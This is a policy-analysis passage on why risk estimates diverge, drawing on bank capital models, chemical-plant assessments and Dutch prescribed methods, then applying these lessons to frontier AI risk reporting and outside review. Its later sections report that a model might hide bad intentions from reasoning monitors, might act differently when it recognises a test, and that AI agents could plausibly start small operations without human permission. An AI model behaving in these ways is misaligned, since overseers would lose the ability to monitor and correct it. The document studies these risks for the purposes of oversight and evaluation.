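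The three-quarters figure is less certain than it sounds. In one of the Committee's calculations, the mix of loan types explained about half of the variation. The Committee tentatively suggested that real risk and practice contributed about equally to the differences within each type of loan, but acknowledged that nobody knows the true risk.

To see how much banks' methods affected their risk estimates, the Committee gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank supplied the estimates it used in its own calculations for the borrowers on the list to which it was exposed. Because the borrowers were the same, any differences had to come almost entirely from the methods.

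The banks ranked borrowers in largely the same order of risk but disagreed about how risky they were. They disagreed most about governments. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks assigned one fixed value to most of their borrowers, and that value differed between banks. If all the banks had used the same loss given default for each government, the variation in risk weights would have fallen by about 70%.

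The Committee also estimated how this affected a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted loans and other assets. It assumed that every bank reported a ratio of 10%, and replaced each bank's own weights for these three kinds of borrower with the median weights. One bank's ratio fell to 7.8% and another's rose to 11.8%, but 22 of the 32 stayed within one percentage point of 10%. This is fairly reassuring, but the three kinds of borrower made up only about 40% of the banks' credit risk, and the effect would be substantially larger if the banks' other estimates differed in the same way.

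Scarce data probably explain part of the disagreement. If a bank expects 2% of its 100,000 credit card customers to default in a year and 3% do, it knows within a year that its estimate was wrong. But if it expects 0.1% of 46 governments to default each year, it should see about one default every 22 years. When the Committee's staff visited banks with unusual results, they found that some had used expert judgement where data were missing or had applied data on medium-sized companies to very large ones.

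It is harder to tell whether banks chose low estimates deliberately. Some gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region. Banks' own weights for companies and other banks were usually lower than the standard weights. Twenty of the banks had higher-than-standard weights for governments, but that isn't much evidence of caution, because the standard weight for a highly rated government is zero.

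### Limits on the banks' models

The Committee had several possible remedies in 2013, including better disclosure, clearer guidance and limits on the estimates. It also saw a danger in making banks too similar, since they might then all react the same way and destabilise the financial system.

The reforms the Committee agreed in December 2017 relied heavily on limits. Banks may no longer estimate their own loss given default for large companies or for other banks, where data are scarce. Many of their remaining estimates now have minimum values. An "output floor" also prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

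Suppose two banks hold identical loans, which the standard method counts as €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. One bank's models give €50 billion and the other's give €70 billion. The floor raises both figures to €72.5 billion, so each bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion and €5.6 billion respectively. This removes the difference between their requirements without showing which bank's estimate was more accurate. The floor also has no effect on a third bank whose models give €95 billion, even if that estimate is much too high.

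The Committee has also introduced common disclosure templates in which banks report their own results beside those of the standard method, so investors can see how much a bank's models lower its figure.

It is still unclear how far the variation has fallen. Under the Committee's timetable, the floor doesn't reach its full level until 2028, and some countries will get there later. The European Central Bank finished a review of large banks' models in 2021, and its corrections raised the risk-weighted assets concerned by about 12%. That suggests the models had been too optimistic by the regulator's standards, but a higher total doesn't show that banks' estimates are now closer to each other.

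### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

Chemical plants offer a cleaner test, because researchers can have several teams with no money at stake assess the same site. A European exercise did this between 1988 and 1990. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) describes it as one of several studies showing that the results depend strongly on expert judgement.

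The later ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) looked for the causes. Seven teams, including the British safety regulator, a consultancy and several research institutes, analysed the same ammonia storage plant (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). They received the same documents, could visit the site and had their questions answered. Six teams then estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen.

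For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The largest gaps often had mundane causes. One team put the frequency of a break in a certain pipe at about 2 in 100 million a year, and another at 7 in 100,000, more than 3,000 times higher. Both assumed that each metre of pipe would break about once in 10 million years, but the first team considered 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, while the second considered 800 metres in use all the time.

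The organisers then told everyone to assume the same pipe length, hours of use and number of deliveries. The table shows how this changed the gaps for five of the accidents.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
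| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Connection between a truck and its unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |

Shared assumptions nearly closed the gap for the first pipe but did little to narrow it for the truck connection. The gap for the truck's tank widened because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly factors of 10 to 100, but in their figures the estimates for four of the eleven accidents still differed by a factor of more than 100.

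One team divided the truck connection accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or workers connect the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Its estimate was 2.1 in 1,000 a year, while no other team's was above 6 in a million. The team may have looked the least reliable because it considered the most causes.

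The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. For a rupture of the ship's tank, different teams assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% of the spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water. Their estimates of how far a dangerous concentration would spread ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. They also interpreted the term "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the refrigerated tank vanished and released everything at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that part of the roof would fail.

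These differences carried through to the final results. The organisers invented a dense population around the plant and asked how many people might die in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. The answers ranged from 20 to 2,000. But the Dutch guideline would have allowed only 10, so every team that made this calculation found the risk too high, and their hundredfold disagreement would not have changed the decision.

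The six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, as the banks had agreed on which borrowers were riskier. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, instead of estimating frequencies. It rated the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, although all six other teams considered it the least likely. Counting failures is misleading without an estimate of how often each one happens.

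A team's own error range doesn't capture disagreements this large. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on equipment reliability, in which each team's stated range was significantly narrower than the spread of values between teams. An assessor can honestly report a narrow range because it leaves out the different choices another assessor would have made.

### The Dutch prescribe one method

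In the Netherlands, such disagreements could decide whether a town was allowed to build houses. Dutch law prohibits new homes and schools where an unprotected person would have more than a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by an accident at a nearby plant. A 2001 comparison found that consultants using different software calculated significantly different risks, so in 2006 the government decided to prescribe one method.

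The method combines a software package, SAFETI-NL, with a manual, *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi versie 3.2* (2009), from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM). The manual specifies which accidents to consider and how often each occurs. For a storage tank, for example, it specifies three accidents: the contents escape all at once, they escape within ten minutes, or they leak through a 10-millimetre hole. The software then calculates how far the harm would reach.

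RIVM staff reviewed the first five years in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013). They found that calculations had become much more uniform and that companies and local authorities argued less about them. Because companies submit their input files, an inspector can rerun the calculation with the same software. Inspectors sometimes find that the data in a company's report don't match its input file, often because someone copied them wrongly.

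Analysts still needed skill to use the standard method. They could get a software licence after a four-day course, and by 2010 about 190 organisations had one. But the country needed only around 250 analyses a year, so many users had little practice and the quality of their work varied widely.

The stronger complaint is that everyone using the prescribed method now makes the same mistakes. Van Xanten and colleagues, most of them members of the Hazardous Substances Council, a Dutch advisory body, call the stability of the results "artificially high". They examined the risk that a road tanker of liquefied petroleum gas bursts at a filling station and causes a fireball. The prescribed failure rate for pressure vessels came from three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. A 1982 Dutch study then reduced their figure at least tenfold without a thorough explanation. The British regulator's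 figure for the likelihood of such an explosion at a fixed installation is 40 to 140 times the Dutch one.

Small changes in this figure can move the risk boundary a long way. At a typical filling station, the 1-in-a-million boundary lies 50 metres from where tankers unload. If the explosion were 50% more likely, the boundary would be at 100 metres, and if it were ten times more likely, at 190 metres. A homeowner 60 metres away would be inside the boundary in both cases, but couldn't tell from a calculation that always gives the same answer.

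Some of the errors make plants look more dangerous than they are. The Dutch formula for deaths from heat predicts that most people within 200 metres of a large fireball would die, compared with 130 metres under the British formula. But there is no reason to expect such errors to cancel out, and the authorities sometimes kept them knowingly. The manual links the chance that escaping gas ignites to the amount released, which van Xanten and colleagues consider physically wrong. The manual's stated reason for keeping this link is agreement with earlier calculations.

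The fixed failure rates also give companies no reason to improve their maintenance, because a company that maintains its tanks well gets the same rate as one that neglects them. According to Uijt de Haag and colleagues, users of the method consider this an important drawback. A company may use a model other than the prescribed one if it can show that its model is better for its case and makes that model available to competitors, but only two such requests were recorded in five years.

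Correcting the method is slow because it is part of the law, and a new risk figure can make land unusable for housing. By 2013, the prescribed software had fallen behind the version its maker sold elsewhere. RIVM worked with others on a procedure for changing the method, the *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology*. RIVM has continued to find errors. Its *Review van de methode voor het berekenen van acute gezondheidsrisico's* concluded that fires in chemical warehouses are more likely than the method assumed, and that an update would probably raise the calculated risk near the warehouses. Comparing two warehouses would not have revealed the problem, because both calculations contained it.

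### Which lessons carry over to AI

Honest estimates of the same AI risk are likely to differ by a factor of 100 or more. Unlike the ammonia teams, AI developers have a commercial reason to favour a low number. They also have no record of AI catastrophes to consult, whereas the ammonia teams had failure rates for pipes and tanks. Developers are more like a bank estimating what it would lose if a rich country defaulted, or the team guessing how often a truck would drive off while still connected. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a large gap between two developers' estimates that one of them is cheating.

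AI assessors may find it harder than banks or chemical engineers to agree on how risks rank. Banks can look up a borrower's credit rating, and chemical engineers share databases of failures, which probably helps them put risks in a similar order. Even so, the owners of two near-identical American reactors ranked the same leak fifth and eighteenth. AI assessors have less shared evidence, so they could easily disagree about whether cyberattacks or biological weapons deserve more attention.

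The ammonia exercise suggests that AI developers could remove some of the largest gaps between their estimates with little effort by agreeing on definitions and basic facts. This would help most where assessors use the same data but apply them to different things, as they did with the length of pipe. It would help much less with the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, because assessors disagree about the probability itself.

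The Dutch experience suggests that regulators should be careful about which values they fix. Suppose a regulator told every developer to assume that safeguards fail 5% of the time. Northfield could cut its real failure rate to 1% and its risk estimate wouldn't change, while a rival whose safeguards failed 30% of the time could publish the same number. Safeguards are also the part of the estimate that developers control and outsiders can test. Because attackers adapt, a fixed failure rate for safeguards would also go out of date much sooner than one for a steel tank.

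## Could AI developers use a common method?

A common method could mean anything from filling in the same form to running the same calculation. The more of the method developers share, the closer their risk estimates will be, whether or not the estimates are right. So far, most efforts have gone into common reporting forms, which require the least agreement.

### How much each agreement would close the gap

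Suppose Northfield and Southmoor each estimate the risk that their own model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Northfield publishes 1 in 50 and Southmoor publishes 1 in 400,000. The table shows how their estimates change as they agree on more.

| What the two companies share | Northfield | Southmoor | Gap | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 50 | 1 in 400,000 | 8,000 | Everything |
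| Reporting fields | 1 in 50 | 1 in 400,000 | 8,000 | Everything, but readers can see it |
| Definitions of harm, period and baseline | 1 in 500 | 1 in 40,000 | 80 | Which attackers they consider |
| Reference scenarios | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20,000 | 40 | How many attackers they assume |
| Estimates of factors outside their control | 1 in 250 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | Whose judgement they use |
| A procedure for questioning experts | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 | 5 | How they measure safeguard failure |
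| One prescribed risk model | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,250 | 2.5 | Their safeguards |

Common reporting fields show why Northfield's and Southmoor's estimates differ, though they don't change the numbers. Northfield's estimate covers ten years and any attack that kills more than 50 people, compared with a world without AI. Southmoor's covers one year and attacks that kill more than 1,000, compared with a world that has its competitors' models. A reader can convert Northfield's 1 in 50 over ten years to about 1 in 500 a year, but can't correct for the size of the attack without knowing how many attacks would kill between 50 and 1,000 people.

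The companies then agree to estimate risk over one year, count attacks that kill more than 50 people, and compare the result with a world without AI. Southmoor's estimate rises fivefold because it now includes smaller attacks. It then doubles because Southmoor must now count attackers who would otherwise have used a rival's model.

Shared definitions don't settle which attackers to consider, and Southmoor has considered only people working alone. The reference scenarios also include small groups with a trained biologist, which doubles its estimate again. Both companies now use the earlier formula for biological attacks (attempts × safeguard failure × success):

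Northfield: 2 × 5% × 2% = 1 in 500

Southmoor: 1 × 1% × 0.5% = 1 in 20,000

Neither company controls the number of attempts, so a government with access to intelligence could supply that figure. If the official figure is four, both estimates rise and the gap between them halves. Sharing a value can also widen the gap. If Southmoor had started with 20 attempts a year, its estimate would have been 1 in 1,000, half of Northfield's. Agreeing on four attempts would then have widened the gap from twofold to 20-fold, because Southmoor's high number of attempts had been offsetting its low values for the other two factors.

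Nobody can look up the chance that an attack succeeds, so each company asked its own experts. A common procedure would specify who may sit on the panel, what information they see, which question they answer and how to combine their answers. The procedure SaferAI used for its cyber risk models is one candidate. Suppose a single panel decides that both companies' AI models give attackers about the same help, and puts the chance of success at 1% for each. The experts may still disagree widely, but neither company can pick the panel that suits it.

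Lastly, the two developers measured safeguard failure differently. Northfield counted the share of testers who got past its filters within a week, while Southmoor counted the share of individual requests that got past its own. The prescribed risk model uses Northfield's measure, which raises Southmoor's failure rate from 1% to 2%. The remaining gap of 2.5 reflects a real difference in safeguards. Readers would no longer see that difference if the model also set a single failure rate for both developers.

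Agreeing on definitions narrows the gap in this example more than anything else, and it requires no new science. The example's figures are invented, but agreeing on basic facts also closed most of one gap at the ammonia plant.

### A reporting standard for biological tests

Developers already have a common form for reporting one kind of evidence, model performance on benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, the test's design and grading, how testers drew out the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baselines, and the developer's interpretation.

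Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria in total, because some are alternatives to each other. The three reports together met 16 of these at least partly, but no single report came close to that number. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve their reporting a lot by copying each other.

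One of the omissions changed what readers would conclude about o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have hidden progress because both models had reached its ceiling. An analyst who used the 59% in a risk model would have concluded that o3 posed no more risk than o1.

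Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

None of the three reports stated which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. This omission matters most for accountability, for the same reason that a developer has to set its risk tolerance before it estimates the risk.

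All three reports came out before STREAM, so they don't show whether developers have adopted it. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it follows the standard, though one could be using the checklist without saying so. The original version of STREAM still appears to be the latest.

Even if every developer adopted STREAM, their risk numbers would be only partly comparable. McCaslin and colleagues designed it to judge how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is, so a poor test with a thorough description would score well. The criteria cover benchmarks but not trials with human participants, and they don't require developers to report a probability of harm. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to other dangers, such as cyberattacks. To cover risk estimates, it would need new fields for the harm, the period, the baseline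 and the risk model.

### What happened when companies answered the same questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a broader reporting scheme for the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 governments started that process in 2023 and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish reports on how they follow the code.

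*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 HAIP reports. Every organisation received the same 39 questions, but the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, so it could answer without explaining how. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and often didn't separate what they already did from what they planned.

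Developers' answers to the same form are comparable only if the questions specify what each answer should describe and in what unit. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding more structured questions and quantitative measurements.

The OECD introduced a second version of its reporting form in May 2026, and several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports between June and September, more than in the whole first round. The OECD had simplified the form partly to attract small firms, so the higher count doesn't show that frontier developers are keener to take part. The OECD will publish an analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027. The tick-boxes will let it count how many organisations test for misuse, for example, but not how often their safeguards fail.

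Participants in the first round of G7 reporting strongly objected to ranking the reports because this could punish honesty and put others off taking part, according to the summary *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies may also resist comparison when it would expose weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on developing the G7 framework had submitted a report.

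The objection about honesty is reasonable while definitions differ, because a ranking would penalize Northfield mainly for including more deaths and more years. That is a reason to agree on definitions before comparing developers. Companies that reject both shared definitions and comparison are asking the public to trust them.

Different official forms are also starting to overlap. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions in the new version of the OECD's form relate to requirements in the EU's AI Act or its Code of Practice. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly, which is about 46% of all the questions. A company can reuse some of its EU paperwork, but it still has to answer more than half of the OECD's questions in a substantially different way.

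### Who could settle the definitions?

The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for developers to agree on definitions, since most of the leading American developers belong to it. Its members' frameworks already overlap in the dangers they cover, but they list broad topics rather than specific scenarios that two companies could assess in the same way.

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members used different baselines. For its assessments before safeguards, Anthropic compared its models with the situation in 2023. Microsoft used currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including rival frontier models, did not. Meta has since changed its baseline.

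The Forum also found no standard figure for how severe a harm has to be. It concluded that harmonised practices would help with the problem of baselines, and said its members were working on standard methods for assessing risk. It did not choose a baseline. A fixed baseline avoids risk creep but could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others ignored it. If the members do choose one together, they will all have an interest in choosing the baseline that produces the smallest numbers.

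Developers could report their risk numbers against two definitions of catastrophe that governments have already written. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the British government's register of national risks counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

International standards bodies could also write the definitions, but their existing standards don't fit frontier AI well. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the main AI risk standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, were largely written for systems that do one narrow task. The bodies' general standards also define risk differently from each other. ISO 31000, for risk management in any organisation, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, for product safety, defines it by the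 probability and severity of harm. A developer using ISO 31000 could therefore list a delayed product launch as a risk, as well as a pandemic. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51, which is also the better starting point for a published risk number.

European rules haven't produced a common method either, because the Code of Practice lets developers express their estimates in words. The EU, the United States and China are each writing their own guidance, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that such separate efforts could duplicate each other or diverge.

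Outside evaluators have made some progress on a standard for their own conduct. SecureBio has tested several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To keep its assessments independent and transparent, it follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and adds its own rules. Evaluators that follow such rules can still calculate risk differently.

### A shared way to calculate

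Researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment propose a full method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. They start from the nuclear industry's method but explain that it can't simply be copied, because nobody can break an AI model down into parts with known failure rates. An AI model may also fail in ways its assessors never considered.

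Their method therefore starts with the model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. For each, the assessor traces how it could lead to harm in society, estimates the likelihood and severity of that harm, and records the evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues say this produces "comparable, quantified absolute risk estimates".

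The assessor chooses a band for each estimate instead of a precise figure because there is little or no past data. A band reflects this uncertainty more honestly, but it makes close comparisons unreliable. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten. Northfield's final estimate of 1 in 500 falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and Southmoor's 1 in 1,250 falls in the next one down, so a 2.5-fold difference looks tenfold. Two other developers with estimates of 1 in 110 and 1 in 900 would share a band, although their estimates differ about eightfold.

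A shared workbook should help different assessors consider the same kinds of danger and record the same information. Assessors still have to estimate the probabilities themselves, so the claim that the workbook's results are comparable needs a test like the one at the ammonia plant, with several teams assessing the same AI model. Without such a test, two developers who use the workbook can't know how much of the difference between their results comes from the assessors.

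In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues cited this method and the framework by Campos and colleagues as emerging work. They described the use of established risk methods for frontier AI as "comparatively limited".

### The case against standardising early

When companies use the same input value, an error in it can go unnoticed, as happened with the Dutch failure rates for pressure vessels. If the real number of attempts in the earlier example is 40 a year, not four, both companies understate the risk tenfold, but one result is still 2.5 times the other and the two look consistent. If one company had estimated four and the other 40, the disagreement would have prompted someone to investigate.

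A standard may also go out of date before anyone can revise it. The OECD took 15 months to replace the first version of its framework, and developers release several generations of models in that time. One reason for the update was the growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A prescribed list of scenarios would be especially likely to miss new dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and a regulator's list would give those companies even less reason to look beyond it.

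Companies may also work towards the template instead of reducing the risk. If Southmoor trained its filters on the published reference scenarios, the filters would fail less often in the assessment than against a real attacker with a different plan. Regulators could limit this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly, but outsiders couldn't then check the whole calculation. Bogen and colleagues worry that companies and readers may come to see the OECD reports as another compliance exercise or as public relations.

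Even a reporting form can narrow what people look for. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for collecting published AI test results, acknowledges that a unified format could displace other ways of documenting evidence. The format could also entrench its designers' idea of a complete evaluation, which draws on research that favours English and the most advanced models.

### Common reporting with several risk models

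These objections apply much more strongly to a single prescribed risk model than to common fields and definitions. Northfield and Southmoor can both report deaths above 50 per year without accepting each other's view of how attacks happen. Common fields can even encourage different models, because an outside analyst can put Northfield's published values into a rival calculation. When every company reports different things, the analyst has to start again for each one.

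Waiting to adopt a common method also has drawbacks. American reactor owners spent years publishing core damage frequencies without agreeing on what counted as core damage. Their disagreement made the numbers harder to use and didn't protect anyone from a shared error.

Shared values for attempts and other outside factors are riskier, but developers could use them without giving up their own. Each would publish one estimate with the shared values and another with its own risk model, much as banks now report their own results beside those of the standard method. Suppose Northfield gets 1 in 500 with the shared values but 1 in 100 with its own model, because its model also includes the risk that thieves steal Heron. Readers could compare the first figure with Southmoor's and use the second to learn what Northfield thinks the common calculation leaves out.

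Publishing both figures would also help to expose errors in the shared values. If five developers all got higher estimates from their own models than from the shared values, the shared values would probably be too low, since the companies have no commercial reason to exaggerate the risk. If all five got lower estimates, the shared values could be too high or the companies could be too optimistic, and someone independent would have to examine the companies' evidence.

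Developers could adopt common fields and definitions now. Shared scenarios and values need an owner who can update them quickly, and should expire after a year unless the owner renews them. Each developer should keep its own figure for the chance that safeguards fail, measured with a common test. A regulator may have to require even the easy steps, such as common definitions, because a company whose estimate looks low under its own definitions has little reason to change them.

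## Should the developer or an outsider make the estimate?

Even with a common method, someone has to judge how often a developer's safeguards fail and how much its model helps an attacker. Northfield knows more about Heron than anyone else, but it gains the most from a low estimate. An outsider could check Northfield's estimate or make a separate one, working either inside the company or from public information.

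| Who makes the estimate | Knowledge | Incentive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The most | Gains from a low estimate | Complete, including freedom to leave things out |
| Developer, with outside review | The developer's, plus whatever the reviewer's questions uncover | The reviewer may want the next invitation | Depends on the agreement |
| Outsider with internal access | Much of what the developer knows | Gains little from a low estimate, but needs the developer's cooperation | Depends on the agreement |
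| Outsider with public information | Only what others have published | Owes the developer nothing | Complete |

Each arrangement has a serious weakness. For about four months, for example, Anthropic knew about the gap in its biological filters, but an outsider relying on public information couldn't have accounted for it in an estimate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the main test of outside review, because METR, a nonprofit, has examined several of them. Its first review covered the trial report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, an internal critique and written answers to its questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

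METR's questions were more useful than its verdict because they led Anthropic to revise what it had said about its own training. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's written reasoning. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of this kind of pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

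Anthropic also fixed many of the problems METR raised during the review. One draft of the review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12, a few of them new. But METR couldn't verify some of the figures it received, and it interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model might have acted differently because it recognised that it was being tested. METR added that it was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That adds little support, since even a year without one would be weak evidence about a rare catastrophe.

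The May 2026 review went further and questioned the evidence behind a rating. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk from automated research "very low", mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so the survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%.

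Five employees didn't choose that answer at first. When Anthropic contacted them, four said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

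Anthropic's argument was also incomplete. Anthropic tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI progress could speed up dangerously even if people still set the direction and models did everything else.

METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research. The absence of such reports is better evidence here than the absence of incidents was in March, because a model that could do the work of a whole research field would probably have shown it after months of public use, whereas a model capable of sabotage might hide that ability.

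METR backed Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, but in May it also said publicly that the company hadn't proved its case, which is some evidence that it isn't too friendly to Anthropic. The larger problem is that it is unclear exactly what METR agreed to. Its October review endorses a "low" risk in the summary and a "very low" risk in the main text. METR's and Anthropic's own estimates could be a hundredfold apart and still appear to agree.

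### What changed after May

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so METR wrote a second version of the May review without the complaint about that account. It recommends reading the original, which describes the report as Anthropic first published it. METR also suggested a larger survey and an answer option of less than 1%.

Outsiders have also reviewed parts of the August 2026 risk report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published what they call a "relatively lightweight" review of the section on misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, as it could the May one, but made no redactions. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons that month, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

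The most important disagreement was over whether Anthropic's models had reached its threshold for automated research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic stated in August that they hadn't. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. METR had far more internal data for this review than it had in May.

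This review also shows how slow the process is. It appeared almost four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had finished training two more models by then. A review this slow can improve the next estimate but comes too late to affect decisions about the models it covers.

### An outsider inside four companies

A reviewer starts from the developer's argument, but an assessor with internal access can build its own argument. METR tried this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

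Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which didn't need the companies' approval. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

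METR assessed whole companies at a set time instead of waiting for a new product. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it argues that this is a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than a review at each public release. A developer's staff may use a model long before customers do, and the model could cause harm in that period too.

The companies still had a lot of control. Until a company approved the release of its unpublished information, it could leave without the public finding out. If Southmoor had joined and then left because METR found a serious weakness, readers would have seen the same four names and not known that a fifth company had taken part. The published findings may therefore cover only the developers that were comfortable with what METR found about them.

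METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR had the same kinds of information about four competing developers from the same month, which removes many of the mismatches that make the developers' own publications hard to compare. But it chose not to compare the four publicly. That decision is understandable, because participation was voluntary and a company that expected to come last might have refused to take part. METR calls the exercise a pilot that wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer rules about disclosure next time.

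METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second edition appears to have come out by late November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new METR evaluations, but these covered public models.

### How much does inside knowledge change the answer?

METR published a deeper study of one company that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing researchers. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

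This measures speed, not the probability of a disaster, but it allows a rare comparison between people with different access. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In September, Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5. These estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but Greenblatt, the outsider without access, was furthest from METR's result.

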